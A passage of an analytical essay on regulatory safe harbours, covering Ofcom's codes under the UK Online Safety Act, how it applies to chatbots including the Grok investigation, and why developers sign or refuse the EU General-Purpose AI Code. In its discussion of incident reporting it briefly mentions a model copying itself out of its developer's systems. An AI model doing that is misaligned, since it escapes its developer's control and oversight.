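The groups also feared that companies would cut back, since a service that already did more than the codes recommend could drop the extra protections and still count as compliant. 5Rights Foundation's *Holes not fixed* warned of a "race to the bottom". For example, the joint briefing said that companies had adapted their services to children of different ages to comply with the Information Commissioner's design code, but that Ofcom had proposed no measures that would distinguish a child of seven from one of 17.

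That example is weaker than it looks, because the Information Commissioner's code is based on data protection law, which still applies to companies that follow Ofcom's codes. Neither document names a company that had cut protections because of the safe harbour, though it would have been early to expect one. The safe harbour still gives companies an incentive to cut any protection that no other law requires.

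The groups also accused Ofcom of giving more weight to companies' costs than to the harm to victims when it chose its measures, and of demanding evidence that only the companies have. They said it had chosen only methods that industry had already tried, which would discourage companies from inventing better ones.

### The objections of companies

Several large companies disliked the safe harbour for a different reason. Airbnb told Ofcom that if the codes were too prescriptive, providers would adopt the recommended measures to comply instead of investing in alternatives that might work better. Meta, Reddit and Booking.com argued that the safe harbour could lead companies to make unnecessary or counterproductive changes. Google and the trade body techUK feared that Ofcom would penalise companies for taking alternative measures. Meta wanted Ofcom to offer more than one way to satisfy each measure.

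Like other companies, Airbnb has an interest in looser rules, but the incentive it described exists, as the competitor in the example above shows. A company that tries something new takes on a legal risk that its more conventional rivals avoid, even if its idea is better for users.

Campaigners and companies both expected firms to do what the codes list and little else. Airbnb and Booking.com shared campaigners' worry that companies would have no reason to go beyond the codes, and some campaigners complained that detailed measures would encourage box-ticking. Campaigners mostly wanted Ofcom to ask for more and to judge companies by whether they reduced harm, while the companies mostly wanted more freedom to choose their own methods.

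### Ofcom's reply

Ofcom rejected the Network's proposal on legal grounds. Schedule 4 requires it to have regard to the principle that providers must be able to understand what a measure entails in practice. A measure that told companies to remove all risks would not meet that principle. The safety duties also require only proportionate steps, and Ofcom said it could not judge whether a measure was proportionate without knowing what companies would have to do. Adding "where proportionate" would not help, because providers still could not tell what they had to do to qualify for the safe harbour.

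Ofcom replied to the companies that the Act already lets them take alternative measures. It acknowledged that some would rather have the safe harbour than run any risk, and that there is a tension between giving clear instructions and leaving room for innovation. It had therefore set outcomes where it thought this appropriate and let companies choose how to reach them. It added that providers are free to do more than the codes recommend.

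Ofcom is right about the catch-all measure. The Act already requires providers to take proportionate steps against the risks they identify. A measure in the same words would add nothing, because a company would have to meet the duty to be treated as meeting it. The Network might have welcomed that result, since it would restore the full duty for everyone, but it would remove the protection that Parliament chose to give.

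The reply is less convincing as a defence of the codes as a whole. Schedule 4 requires Ofcom to "have regard to" clarity and proportionality, which gives it some latitude. The wording on safety is stronger, since Ofcom "must ensure" that its measures are compatible with pursuing the Act's safety objectives. These include protecting users from harm connected with a service's algorithms and features, and taking account of the needs of children at different ages. The joint briefing adds that the Act defines a measure as any step or action and does not require it to be narrow. The Online Safety Act Network's *Statement on Ofcom's Illegal Harms Code of Practice* concludes that Ofcom chose an interpretation that does not use all the flexibility available to it.

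Ofcom's general measures support the Network on this point, since they show that a measure can be clear enough without being narrow. Ofcom could, for example, recommend that a company choose and test at least one safeguard for every risk it has rated high, and record the result. Officials could check whether the company had done so, and Ofcom could estimate the cost. The safeguard might still be poor, but the photo-sharing app could no longer keep its protection while doing nothing about its disappearing posts.

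It correctly says that companies may do more than the codes recommend, but this does not answer the objection that the safe harbour removes a legal reason to do so.

### What has changed since 2025

Ofcom has answered the critics by adding measures one at a time. In November 2026 the government laid the rest of the package before Parliament, consisting of amendments to four codes and a new code on proactive technologies (DCMS's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) lists them). The minister responsible, Ian Murray, described the main additions (Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*). Certain services should:

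- use technology to find child sexual abuse images that nobody has identified before
- use hash matching to detect terrorist material
- ban users who share child sexual abuse content
- keep suspected illegal content out of children's recommended feeds while they assess it

This closes some of the gaps that campaigners identified. The joint briefing complained that the codes left out proactive moderation, which some companies already used. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on extending proactive technology to more kinds of harm. None of the measures Murray described would require a company to deal with every serious risk it finds.

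Ofcom also shows signs of becoming more willing to act on incomplete evidence. For the hash-matching measure, it lacked robust figures on the benefits and could not estimate the monetary value of the psychological harm to victims. It still gave that harm "significant weight", according to DSIT's *Explanatory Memorandum to Draft Amendments to the Illegal Content Codes of Practice*. This partly answers the criticism that Ofcom counts only the costs to business, though a single measure does not prove a change of policy.

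Campaigners still object to the safe harbour. 5Rights Foundation's *The UK's Online Safety Act turns two* repeated that it could reduce child safety to box-ticking, and called for Ofcom to judge compliance by whether services reduce harm. That would require Parliament to change section 49, or Ofcom to write many more measures that specify outcomes.

The slow pace of change has itself drawn complaints. The Network warned in the first consultation that a safe harbour tied to fixed measures would struggle to keep up with technology, and the timetable of the 2025 package supports that warning. Ofcom told a House of Lords committee in 2026 that it has to consult, gather robust evidence, respect human rights law and hear companies' objections. Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, considers this a fair account of what happens when Parliament leaves the details to a regulator.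 Such a broad scheme was always likely to take years. These procedural safeguards are also hard to give up, because critics who think the Act leads companies to remove too much lawful speech rely on them.

The same committee is examining whether the Act has worked as its designers intended. At a hearing on 3 November 2026, part of the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026), the chair asked whether the Act could still achieve its original aims. The witnesses included Baroness Kidron, who founded 5Rights, and Lorna Woods, who advises the Online Safety Act Network.

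Ministers did not use their power to direct changes to either of the two amendments that Ofcom fast-tracked, but they can now act without waiting for a code. Reed Smith's *UK Government gains a faster route to regulation on online safety* explains that section 214A of the Online Safety Act, added by the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, lets them restrict children's access to online services by regulations. The government plans to use regulations to ban social media for under-16s. In its *Open letter on reminding services of their duties under the OSA* (2026), Ofcom told companies that it would consider whether the new rules require changes to its codes, and would consult before making any.

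Platforms will also have a new duty to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report. A fixed deadline leaves much less room for a code to define what counts as compliance. Section 49 protects providers only on the duties it lists, so whether they can rely on a safe harbour for any of these new requirements depends on how Parliament and ministers draft them.

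## Which AI services can rely on Ofcom's codes?

An AI developer can rely on Ofcom's codes only for a product that the Online Safety Act regulates as a user-to-user or search service. The Act places no duties on models themselves, so a developer could rely on the codes for one app while another app built on the same model falls outside the Act. As of December 2026, the Act still does not cover private chatbots that neither search the web nor let users share anything.

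### How the Act sorts AI products

Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) sets out its reading of the law. The letter followed several incidents, including one in which users of a chatbot platform made "virtual clones" of dead children. The table applies that reading to five kinds of product.

| Product | Does the Act cover it? | Could a code protect its provider? |
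|---|---|---|
| Chatbot whose users can share bots or outputs | Yes, as a user-to-user service | Yes |
| Chatbot that searches the live web | Yes, as a search service | Yes, for its duties as a search service |
| Image generator inside a social network | Yes, as part of a user-to-user service | Yes, though most measures concern what users share |
| Private one-to-one chatbot with no web search | No | No |
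| Tool that produces pornographic images, video or audio | Yes, under Part 5 | No, Ofcom issues only guidance on Part 5 |

A chatbot becomes a user-to-user service when users can share its answers or pictures with other users, for example in a group chat, or can build their own bots and offer them to others. Ofcom treats everything a user-made bot produces as user-generated content. A platform with a library of user-made characters therefore has the full set of duties, and can use the safe harbour for those that the codes cover.

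A tool that can search more than one website or database is a search service. Ofcom's example is a chatbot that answers a health question with live results from advice websites and patient forums. A shop's assistant that searches only the shop's own website would not qualify.

Many assistants search the web for some questions and answer others from what the model learned in training. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the government explains the gap in the law by saying that some services generate content directly from a model. By that logic, an assistant might be a regulated search service while some of its answers fall outside the search duties. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* suggests that output from a chatbot the provider itself controls may not be regulated content. The provider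 would then have no safety duty for that output and would not need a code.

When a user posts an AI-generated image on a social network, Ofcom regulates it exactly as it would a photograph, whether the user made it with the network's own image generator or elsewhere. The law is less clear about the image before the user posts it, when only they can see it.

Part 5 of the Act requires providers that publish or display pornography themselves to use highly effective age checks so that children cannot normally see it. Section 49 does not cover this duty, so following Ofcom's guidance does not guarantee that Ofcom will find a provider compliant. Part 5 applies to images, video and audio, but not to a chatbot that produces erotic content only as text. A pornographic image generator that lets users share their creations also has Part 3 duties, and the codes can protect it on those.

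Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* acknowledges that the Act does not cover some chatbots or what they produce. According to RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026), many standalone chatbots are outside the Act unless they let users interact with each other, search the internet or generate pornography. Developers of these excluded chatbots cannot use the safe harbour, but they do not need it because they have no duties under the Act.

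This boundary depends more on a product's features than on its dangers. A developer could take a chatbot outside Part 3 by removing the share button and the web search, without making the model any safer. The government accepts that two chatbots posing a similar risk can have different protections. This could affect many people. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that eight in 10 children and about two thirds of adults use chatbots, and that both groups turn to them for companionship. These figures include chatbots that the Act already covers, so they do not measure how many people use the ones it leaves out.

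### The power to regulate more chatbots

In February 2026 the UK government promised to move fast to "force all AI chatbot providers" to follow the Online Safety Act's illegal content duties. Ten months later, it has the power to do so but has not used it.

The power comes from the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*. The law firm Wiggin says the Act amended section 216 of the Online Safety Act. The Secretary of State can now make regulations to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from people using AI services to commit priority offences, the crimes the Online Safety Act treats as most serious. Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* reported that the amendment, as proposed, would let ministers change any provision of the Online Safety Act in relation to such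 content.

On 8 December the government began consulting on how to use this power. Reuters reports that it proposes a new category of AI services under Ofcom's supervision and is asking only how to close the gap. According to DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), the consultation also covers image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf. Each provider would have to judge how likely its service is to generate illegal content and lower that risk. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to lay regulations before Parliament later that year.

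In its announcement, DCMS did not commit to a code or a safe harbour for the new category. Section 49 would not apply automatically to new duties. Ministers could add those duties to the ones section 49 covers, or extend the existing illegal content duties, which it already covers, to AI services. The second option seems simpler and is closer to what the government promised in February.

Even then, a provider would need a code with measures for its kind of service. The two amendments that Ofcom fast-tracked in 2026 each took at least 15 months from consultation to taking effect. If ministers also extended the rule that a duty starts only when its first code is in force, chatbot providers might have no enforceable duties until 2028 or later. Otherwise, providers could have duties for a year or more without a safe harbour, and would have to persuade Ofcom that their own measures were good enough.

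The power is also limited to illegal content and priority offences, while the existing Act goes further and protects children from some content that is legal for adults. A private chatbot that encouraged a child's eating disorder might therefore stay outside the children's safety duties. Ministers may be able to use their separate power to restrict children's access to online services, but that would not necessarily change what a chatbot produces.

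According to Wiggin, the Crime and Policing Act also makes it a criminal offence to make, supply or make available a chatbot that produces certain prohibited content. Following an Ofcom code would not be a defence, because section 49 of the Online Safety Act concerns only duties under that Act. The official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) still marks some provisions as prospective, meaning they are not yet in force.

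### Ofcom's investigation of X

Ofcom's most important case about an AI product concerns Grok, a chatbot made by xAI and built into the social network X. GRC Report's *Ofcom Turns Up the Heat on AI & Platform Safety* describes reports that, in January 2026, people used Grok's account on X to create and share undressed images of real people and sexualised images of children. Ofcom gave X until 9 January to explain how it was complying with the Online Safety Act. After reviewing the answer, it opened a formal investigation on 12 January.

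Ofcom's investigation covers X's provider but not xAI. In February, Ofcom said the law limits its ability to investigate the creation of illegal images by standalone chatbots, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law* (2026). Ofcom said it would examine whether X had assessed and mitigated the risk of sexual deepfakes spreading on the network. xAI, which has signed the safety chapter of the EU Code, therefore faces no equivalent British investigation over its standalone Grok app. The Information Commissioner has opened a separate investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*

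Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the four groups of duties originally at issue: assessing the risk of illegal content, protecting users from it, assessing risks to children, and protecting children from harmful content. Ofcom used its formal powers to collect evidence from X. According to Digital Policy Alert, it also announced a behavioural audit for February and March, in which its researchers would use their own accounts and devices to examine X and Grok on X. Such an audit can show how a product behaves in practice, which a company's documents may not.

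On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and related reporting duties. It had found that accounts without a completed age check could sometimes see pornography on X that should have been age-gated. X fixed this at once. Ofcom said the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. It made no finding on the duties to protect children and kept the option of returning to them.

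The investigation has not yet produced a decision on Grok. In its October update, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom was still considering whether it had grounds for a provisional notice of contravention, which would let X respond to specific findings. It planned another update before the end of the year. The clearest practical change, the removal of the function that made the images, came from outside the formal process. The government says its own criticism of the images led to the removal.

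### Has a code played any part in the case?

Ofcom has not reported that X used a code as a defence, and its case page cites sections of the Act but no code. When Ofcom launched the investigation, it described its task as judging whether sites had taken "appropriate steps" to protect people, which is a question about the duty itself. The codes are still likely to matter indirectly, because section 50 requires Ofcom to take them into account where they are relevant.

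X would have a complete defence on the duty to protect users from illegal content if it could show that it took every recommended measure that applied to it. Section 49 depends on the measures a company takes, not on their results, so the spread of the images would not by itself defeat this defence, even though it might suggest that X's moderation was poor. The hash-matching measure for intimate images took effect only on 30 September, so Ofcom cannot use it to judge what X did in January.

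X cannot rely on any code for its risk assessment, however. The Act requires a provider to carry out a new assessment before making a significant change to its service, and giving millions of people an image generator would presumably count. If X gave little or no thought to how users might misuse Grok, Ofcom could find a breach even if X had followed the code perfectly.

X might also argue that some of the images were not user-generated content, because Grok's own account posted them. Taylor Wessing raised the same doubt about provider-controlled chatbots. The argument looks weak where a user asked for the image in a public thread and others could see the result, since the user was using X to create and spread it. But the Act's drafters mainly had human users in mind, and a final decision against X would be an early test of how broadly their definitions apply.

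### Do moderation measures suit a model that makes the content?

In its 2024 letter, Ofcom picked out five measures from its draft codes that would help with generative AI. It said providers should name a person accountable for compliance, take illegal posts down quickly, give moderators enough resources and training, use highly effective age checks where needed, and make it easy to report content and complain.

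The accountable person and the age checks work as well for a chatbot as for a forum. The other three measures work best when other people can see the content. If a chatbot encourages someone to attempt suicide, deleting the message an hour later may achieve nothing. A user who asked for an illegal image is unlikely to report it. The government similarly notes that chatbots talk to one person in private, often for hours, which makes harm hard for parents and regulators to find.

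Hash matching also has limited value against new images, because a freshly generated picture has no fingerprint in the database. It could stop people from reposting the picture once someone had identified it, or from uploading a known image for the generator to alter. In September, Ofcom (2026) presented its measures on intimate images and deepfakes as a way to stop such images from spreading, which fairly describes what hash matching can do.

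The amendments that went to Parliament in November are more relevant to generative AI. Technology that detects previously unidentified abuse images could also catch generated ones, and IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026) confirms that the measures extend to AI-generated material. Murray says that services should also ban users who "generate", share or upload child abuse content. This measure covers the act of generation, but it applies to the user and does not change the model.

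A developer can do more at an earlier stage by removing illegal material from the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, testing it before release, and checking prompts and outputs automatically. The EU Code includes measures of this kind, but none of the five measures that Ofcom picked out in 2024 deals with how a provider builds or tests a model. The Online Safety Act's duties are still broad enough to require such steps. A user-to-user service must mitigate the risk of people using it to commit priority offences, and an image generator that produces illegal pictures on request creates that risk.

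The gap between the duty and the measures could give some companies too much protection. A social network might moderate posts exactly as the code recommends, leave its image generator with weak safeguards, and still claim the safe harbour for its illegal content duty. This resembles the earlier example of the app with disappearing posts, except that here the provider's own tool makes the harmful content. The code's general measures on managing risk would again be of little use to Ofcom if the network had discussed the danger, recorded it and decided to do little.

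Automatic checks on a chatbot's output might be the most useful addition to the codes, but they could be ruled out because codes cannot recommend proactive technology for private messages. It is unclear whether a conversation with a chatbot would count as private. Ministers could clarify this in the new regulations if their power to amend the Act is as wide as it appeared when they proposed that power.

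Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, expects that chatbots would need tailored rules, but objects that these would complicate legislation that is already too prescriptive. Fava is probably right that tailored rules are needed, and the complexity seems worth accepting. Applying the existing measures to private chatbots would be simpler, but it would give providers a safe harbour for steps that often come too late. Ofcom could limit the extra detail by setting outcomes. For example, a code could recommend that providers test whether a model will produce each main type of illegal content, correct the failures before release, and repeat the tests after major updates. Developers could choose their own methods, and officials could check the test records.

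## Why do some developers sign the EU Code and others refuse?

Developers have the same legal duties whether or not they sign the EU Code. Signatories can show that they meet those duties by relying on measures the Commission has already found adequate, while other developers must show it in their own way. Signing probably suits a large company that already does most of what the Code requires. It is less attractive to a company that objects to particular measures, or that thinks precise promises would make its failures easier to find.

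### What the Commission offers

In its July 2025 invitation to sign, the European Commission promised signatories "greater predictability and reduced administrative burden". Its guidelines and its FAQ on signing describe how it will treat signatories and non-signatories.

| | Company that signs | Company that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Main question for officials | Does the company adhere to the Code? | Do the company's own measures meet the Act? |
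| What the company provides | The documents that the Code requires | A report on its measures and an explanation of how they ensure compliance |
| Requests for information and model access | Possible | Possible, and perhaps more frequent |
| Fines | The Commission may count implemented commitments in the company's favour | The company has no such commitments to cite |

The focus on adherence is probably the most valuable part of this offer, because signatories can predict most of what officials will ask. Some reports overstated the offer. Euronews (2025) wrote that signatories are "deemed compliant" with the AI Act, but only the British scheme offers deemed compliance.

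The Commission also promises signatories more trust because they are open about what they do, but OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, still faced a formal inquiry.

The European Commission's good-faith treatment of new signatories was less valuable than it sounds. The Commission said it would not necessarily consider them to have broken their commitments if they had not yet put some measures in place, but it could not take enforcement action against anyone until August 2026. In its guidelines, it also accepted that companies using alternative measures might need time, and promised particular consideration to those releasing their first model with systemic risk. The main benefit for signatories was a chance to fix problems with the AI Office's help. The FAQ gives no end date for this leniency, but the Commission justified it by the Code's recent publication, which is now a weak reason.

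Any reduction in fines is also uncertain. The Commission must consider commitments under a code when it sets a fine, but in paragraph 96 of the guidelines it says only that it "may" treat them as a mitigating factor, depending on the circumstances, and it gives no percentage. Signing alone would not reduce a fine, because the company must also have implemented the commitments.

### What a company that refuses must show

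Under paragraph 95 of the guidelines, the Commission expects non-signatories to report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these ensure compliance. It suggests a gap analysis, in which a company compares its measures with those in the Code.

For example, a developer that tests its models for cyber risks entirely in-house would note in a gap analysis that the Code normally requires independent evaluators as well. It would have to explain why its own tests are good enough to satisfy Article 55, perhaps by describing its testers' skill and their independence from the team that built the model. Officials would judge whether that explanation was convincing.

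Officials therefore assess a non-signatory's whole approach case by case, comparing it with the Code. They have to examine each signatory's conduct too, but they have already accepted the measures it is supposed to follow. A non-signatory must first persuade them that its own measures could be adequate, and then that it carried them out properly.

A company that refuses to sign the EU Code is free to depart from it, but still has to study it and explain how its own measures differ. A British service that takes alternative measures has to give a similar explanation, but it gives up a much stronger protection than any EU signatory has.

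Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information, and for access to evaluate their models, throughout a model's life. The Commission explains that the AI Office will understand less about how these developers comply, so it expects to need more detail from them, including about changes they make to a model after its release.

The guidelines do not bind companies, and the Act does not mention a gap analysis, so a company that refuses to sign could explain how it complies in another way. The developer of a model with systemic risk would still have regular contact with officials, because the AI Office expects all such developers to report proactively.

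### Who has signed, and why the list shrank

On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply, the European Commission announced 26 signatories (Kroet, 2025), including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The number later rose to at least 28, according to an undated version of the Commission's list. In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies, plus xAI for its one chapter.

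The European Commission's list had already fallen to the same 21 names by 1 August 2026, the day before the Commission gained its power to fine. The missing names include Cyber Institute, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, which all appear in ciplawyer.cn's (2025) copy of the August 2025 list.

The Commission has given no public reason for the removals. Some companies may have withdrawn because they did not want to be bound by the commitments once fines were possible. Or the AI Office may have removed companies that did not develop general-purpose models. It had invited "potential future" providers to sign, so a company could join the list without having a model that the Act regulates.

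Both explanations fit the timing. A company with no such model had no Chapter V duties to show compliance with, so it would have lost little by leaving. None of the leading developers left, so the removals are poor evidence that those developers have turned against the Code.

The number of signatories is not a good measure of the Code's reach, because a few companies develop most of the models with systemic risk and most of those companies signed. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, described Meta as the notable exception among leading Western developers.

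### Meta's refusal

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the Code created "legal uncertainties" for developers and contained measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*. Meta also said it shared other businesses' concerns about "over-reach".

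The complaint about scope has some basis, since the Code normally calls for outside evaluators, which the Act does not expressly require. The Commission describes opting out only of whole chapters, so a company that objected to this measure would have to accept it or reject the entire safety chapter.

The complaint about uncertainty is weaker. The Code leaves important terms open, such as what counts as an "appropriate" safeguard, but a company that refuses to sign still has to interpret the Act, which is shorter and vaguer, and must expect officials to compare its measures with the Code. Refusing removes one uncertainty, which is whether officials will decide that the company has broken a promise.

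In November 2026 the European Commission (2026) listed Meta among the signatories of the separate code on marking and labelling AI-generated content, together with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. That code had 266 signatories, but it also covers businesses that only use generative AI, so its total is not comparable with that of the General-Purpose AI Code. Meta's signature suggests that it objects to the contents of the General-Purpose AI Code rather than to codes of practice in general.

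Soares reported that Meta had still not signed the General-Purpose AI Code by the end of July 2026, and Meta was not on the September list.

### xAI's partial signature

xAI accepted the part it considered useful. In a statement of 31 July 2025, it said that the AI Act and the Code have a portion that promotes safety, but that other parts were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions were "clearly over-reach" (The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025)).

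Google raised a similar concern about copyright but signed all three chapters. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, the company warned that departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals and requirements that expose trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. Still, it thought the final text was better than the first version and hoped the Code would give Europeans access to secure AI tools. Both companies disliked the copyright provisions, so that objection alone cannot explain why only one rejected the copyright chapter.

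### Why the others signed

OpenAI's main argument for signing was that it already worked in much the way the Code required. It wrote in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* that signing reinforced its existing safety and transparency measures. It mentioned its Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, and the system cards that describe the abilities and risks of its new models. A company in this position has to do relatively little extra to follow the Code.

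OpenAI also had commercial reasons to be on good terms with European governments. In the same announcement, it launched a European programme that included data centres, education projects and government partnerships. It made its signature conditional on the AI Board approving the existing version of the Code, which suggests that it also cared about the Code's legal role.

Anthropic said the Code advanced the transparency, safety and accountability it had long supported. It also argued that flexible safety standards could preserve innovation and help more people adopt AI. Its case was more positive than Google's, though both companies linked signing to Europe's economic growth.

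In July 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company was likely to sign the Code but needed to read the documents first. He welcomed the AI Office's "direct engagement" with industry (Reuters, as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). Microsoft was on the Commission's list of signatories by August.

The French developer Mistral AI was the first leading company to commit to the Code, followed by OpenAI on 11 July 2025, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Mistral does not seem to have explained its decision in any detail. Aleph Alpha, a smaller European signatory, praised the AI Office's preference for dialogue and the way obligations scale with a provider's size.

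These statements are better evidence of what companies wanted the public and the Commission to hear than of why they signed or refused. Signatories had an interest in looking responsible, and Meta had an interest in discrediting rules it hoped to see relaxed. No company has published an estimate of what signing would cost or how it would affect the risk of a fine.

### Chinese developers

The largest Chinese developers have not signed the Code. Kris Yotam's wiki names Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek as non-signatories, and none of them is on the September 2026 list. They do not appear to have given public reasons.

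Developers that refuse to sign may see less benefit in good relations with the Commission if they earn little in Europe. They may also not want to give a foreign regulator details of their security and future models, or may doubt that the Commission could collect a fine from them. These reasons are conjecture. The Act applies to any developer that places general-purpose models on the EU market, whether or not it signs the Code.

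### When does signing pay?

A company that cared only about cost would sign if:

*cost of following the Code + expected penalties as a signatory < cost of another route + expected penalties as a non-signatory*

The expected penalty is the chance of a fine multiplied by its size. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it is €3 billion for a company with a turnover of €100 billion and €15 million for one with a turnover of €200 million.

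The maximum fines in the table below follow from the Act, but the costs and probabilities are invented. The calculation covers one year and assumes that any fine would be the maximum.

| | Large company signs | Large company refuses | Small company signs | Small company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of compliance (invented) | €60 million | €45 million | €1.5 million | €1.2 million |
| Maximum fine | €3 billion | €3 billion | €15 million | €15 million |
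| Chance of that fine (invented) | 1% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Expected fine | €30 million | €60 million | €0.15 million | €0.3 million |
| Total | €90 million | €105 million | €1.65 million | €1.5 million |

On these numbers, the large company should sign and the small one should refuse. Cutting the chance of a maximum fine by one percentage point is worth €30 million to the large company but only €150,000 to the small one, so the small company's decision depends mostly on which route is cheaper.

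For many small companies, signing the Code could well be cheaper than paying lawyers to design and defend an alternative. If their models don't carry systemic risk, they need to follow only the transparency and copyright chapters, and they can use a ready-made form for the documentation. A small company might also fear a fine more than the table suggests, since €15 million is 7.5% of its turnover, compared with 3% for the large company.

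The large company's best choice depends on the invented numbers. If a typical fine were a tenth of the maximum, signing would cost the company €63 million in total and refusing would cost €51 million, so it should refuse. A discount for signatories would matter less. If the Commission cut a signatory's maximum fine by a fifth, the expected fine would fall from €30 million to €24 million.

Nobody can yet estimate these probabilities well, because the Commission has announced no fines under Chapter V. Pressure from the US government could lower them for American companies. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". A company might expect such threats to make the Commission more cautious, although they had not stopped it from fining Google.

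The table also leaves out some of the largest possible costs. An order to withdraw a model could cost a developer more than a fine. Bertuzzi notes that companies might launch their most advanced models in the EU a few weeks late while they finish their compliance work. If signing shortened that delay because officials already knew the company's procedures, the extra sales could exceed the cost of the paperwork. But signing could also delay a launch if the company had to wait for outside evaluators.

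### Could signing make a company easier to catch?

Signing could raise the chance of a fine, rather than lower it as assumed above, because a signatory makes precise promises that officials can easily check. If the large company's chance of a fine were 2% as a signatory and 1% as a non-signatory, signing would cost it €120 million in total and refusing would cost it €75 million.

A signatory, for example, promises to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, whereas the Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" and sets no fixed number of days. The Commission interprets this duty, in paragraph 103 of its guidelines, as covering serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's parameters or a model copying itself out of the developer's systems. A signatory that reported such a breach after eight days would have missed its deadline, while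 a non-signatory could argue that it had acted promptly.

Missing the Code's deadline does not in itself breach the Act, but it gives officials a reason to look more closely at a developer. The documents a signatory sends can also give them a reason.

A signature also gives the Commission a public promise to cite. When its spokesperson Thomas Regnier discussed Anthropic's models in April 2026, including cybersecurity models not yet available in the EU, he pointed out that Anthropic had committed to the Code and spoke of the obligation to assess and mitigate risks in that framework (RTÉ, *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*). With a non-signatory, the Commission would have had to rely on the Act alone, which is harder to invoke for a model that is not on the EU market.

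A small company could perhaps avoid attention by refusing to sign. If the AI Office concentrates its few safety staff on the most capable models, as Touzet recommended, officials will rarely examine a small developer in detail. They would examine a large developer whether or not it signed, and its refusal would be conspicuous.

A large non-signatory that explained its measures vaguely would also give the AI Office a reason to send a formal request. The company could then give a more precise answer or risk a fine for an incomplete or misleading one. After a serious incident, the company would need evidence that it had taken reasonable care. A signatory should already have that evidence on file, but a non-signatory would have it only if it had chosen to keep similar records.

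The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic do not show which effect is stronger. Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents and then received formal requests for more, which might persuade other developers to volunteer less. But the incidents were already public and serious enough to draw questions even if the companies had not signed the Code. No comparable incident at a non-signatory is public, so it is unclear how the Commission would have treated one.

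Precise promises probably make it easier to catch signatories for minor lapses, such as late reports. But if a large developer had a serious failure, it would probably be worse off as a non-signatory, because it would lack good records.

### Is the Code voluntary in practice?

When the Commission confirmed the Code as a compliance tool, the US administration accused it of forcing American companies to sign, MLex reported. The argument is that a code isn't really voluntary if refusing to sign it brings more demands from the regulator. A non-signatory has to explain its measures, may have to compare them with the Code one by one, and can expect more requests for information and model access. A company might sign just to avoid these demands, even if it thought some of the Code's measures were unnecessary.

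In July 2025, around the time the Commission published the Code and its guidelines, EU sources said that companies could choose whether to sign, but would need other proof of compliance if they declined (TechInformed). The Commission says it makes extra requests of non-signatories because the AI Office knows little about companies that have not committed to the Code's reporting. It does not present these requests as a punishment.

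That explanation is reasonable, at least for the requests. A regulator needs information to judge whether a company complies, and signatories agree in advance to provide it. If the explanation is true, a non-signatory that volunteered equally detailed information should receive no more requests than a signatory. The first formal requests are consistent with this, since they reportedly went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, but outsiders cannot check whether the office treated cooperative non-signatories and signatories alike.

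The explanation is less satisfactory where the Code goes beyond the Act. If officials faulted a company for not using outside evaluators simply because the Code calls for them, they would be imposing a rule that the legislators did not write. A non-signatory could challenge this in the EU courts, arguing that its internal tests met Article 55. But many companies would rather hire the evaluators than spend years in court, so the Code could affect what they do even though it does not bind them.

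Meta's experience counts against the claim that signing is compulsory. By early December 2026, it had refused for more than a year, and the Commission had announced no fine or order against it. But this shows only that a very large company has the resources to refuse. A smaller developer of a model with systemic risk would feel far more pressure to sign if it had few lawyers and no spare safety staff to answer repeated requests.

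## Do safe harbours raise or lower safety standards?

A safe harbour could raise standards by bringing careless companies up to a common minimum, or lower them by giving careful companies a reason to stop there. Older schemes have had mixed results, depending heavily on who checks compliance and what happens to risks the code leaves out. The limited data on AI developers so far shows no clear improvement among companies that signed the EU Code.

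### Floor or ceiling

Under the floor hypothesis, a code does the most good at companies that would otherwise do little. It saves them the work of determining what the law requires, and the promise of protection makes compliance worth the expense. Under the ceiling hypothesis, that promise also discourages companies from going beyond the code, because the extra spending brings no further protection. Campaigners and several large companies put versions of the ceiling argument to Ofcom.

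*The AI Act's GPAI Code* describes another way a ceiling could form. Some commitments in a code may go further than the law requires. If the regulator enforces these as strictly as the legal duties, companies lose their reason to promise more than the minimum. The article suggests that the Commission could state publicly that it will not punish companies for falling short on these extra commitments, or could protect companies that tried in good faith to keep them.

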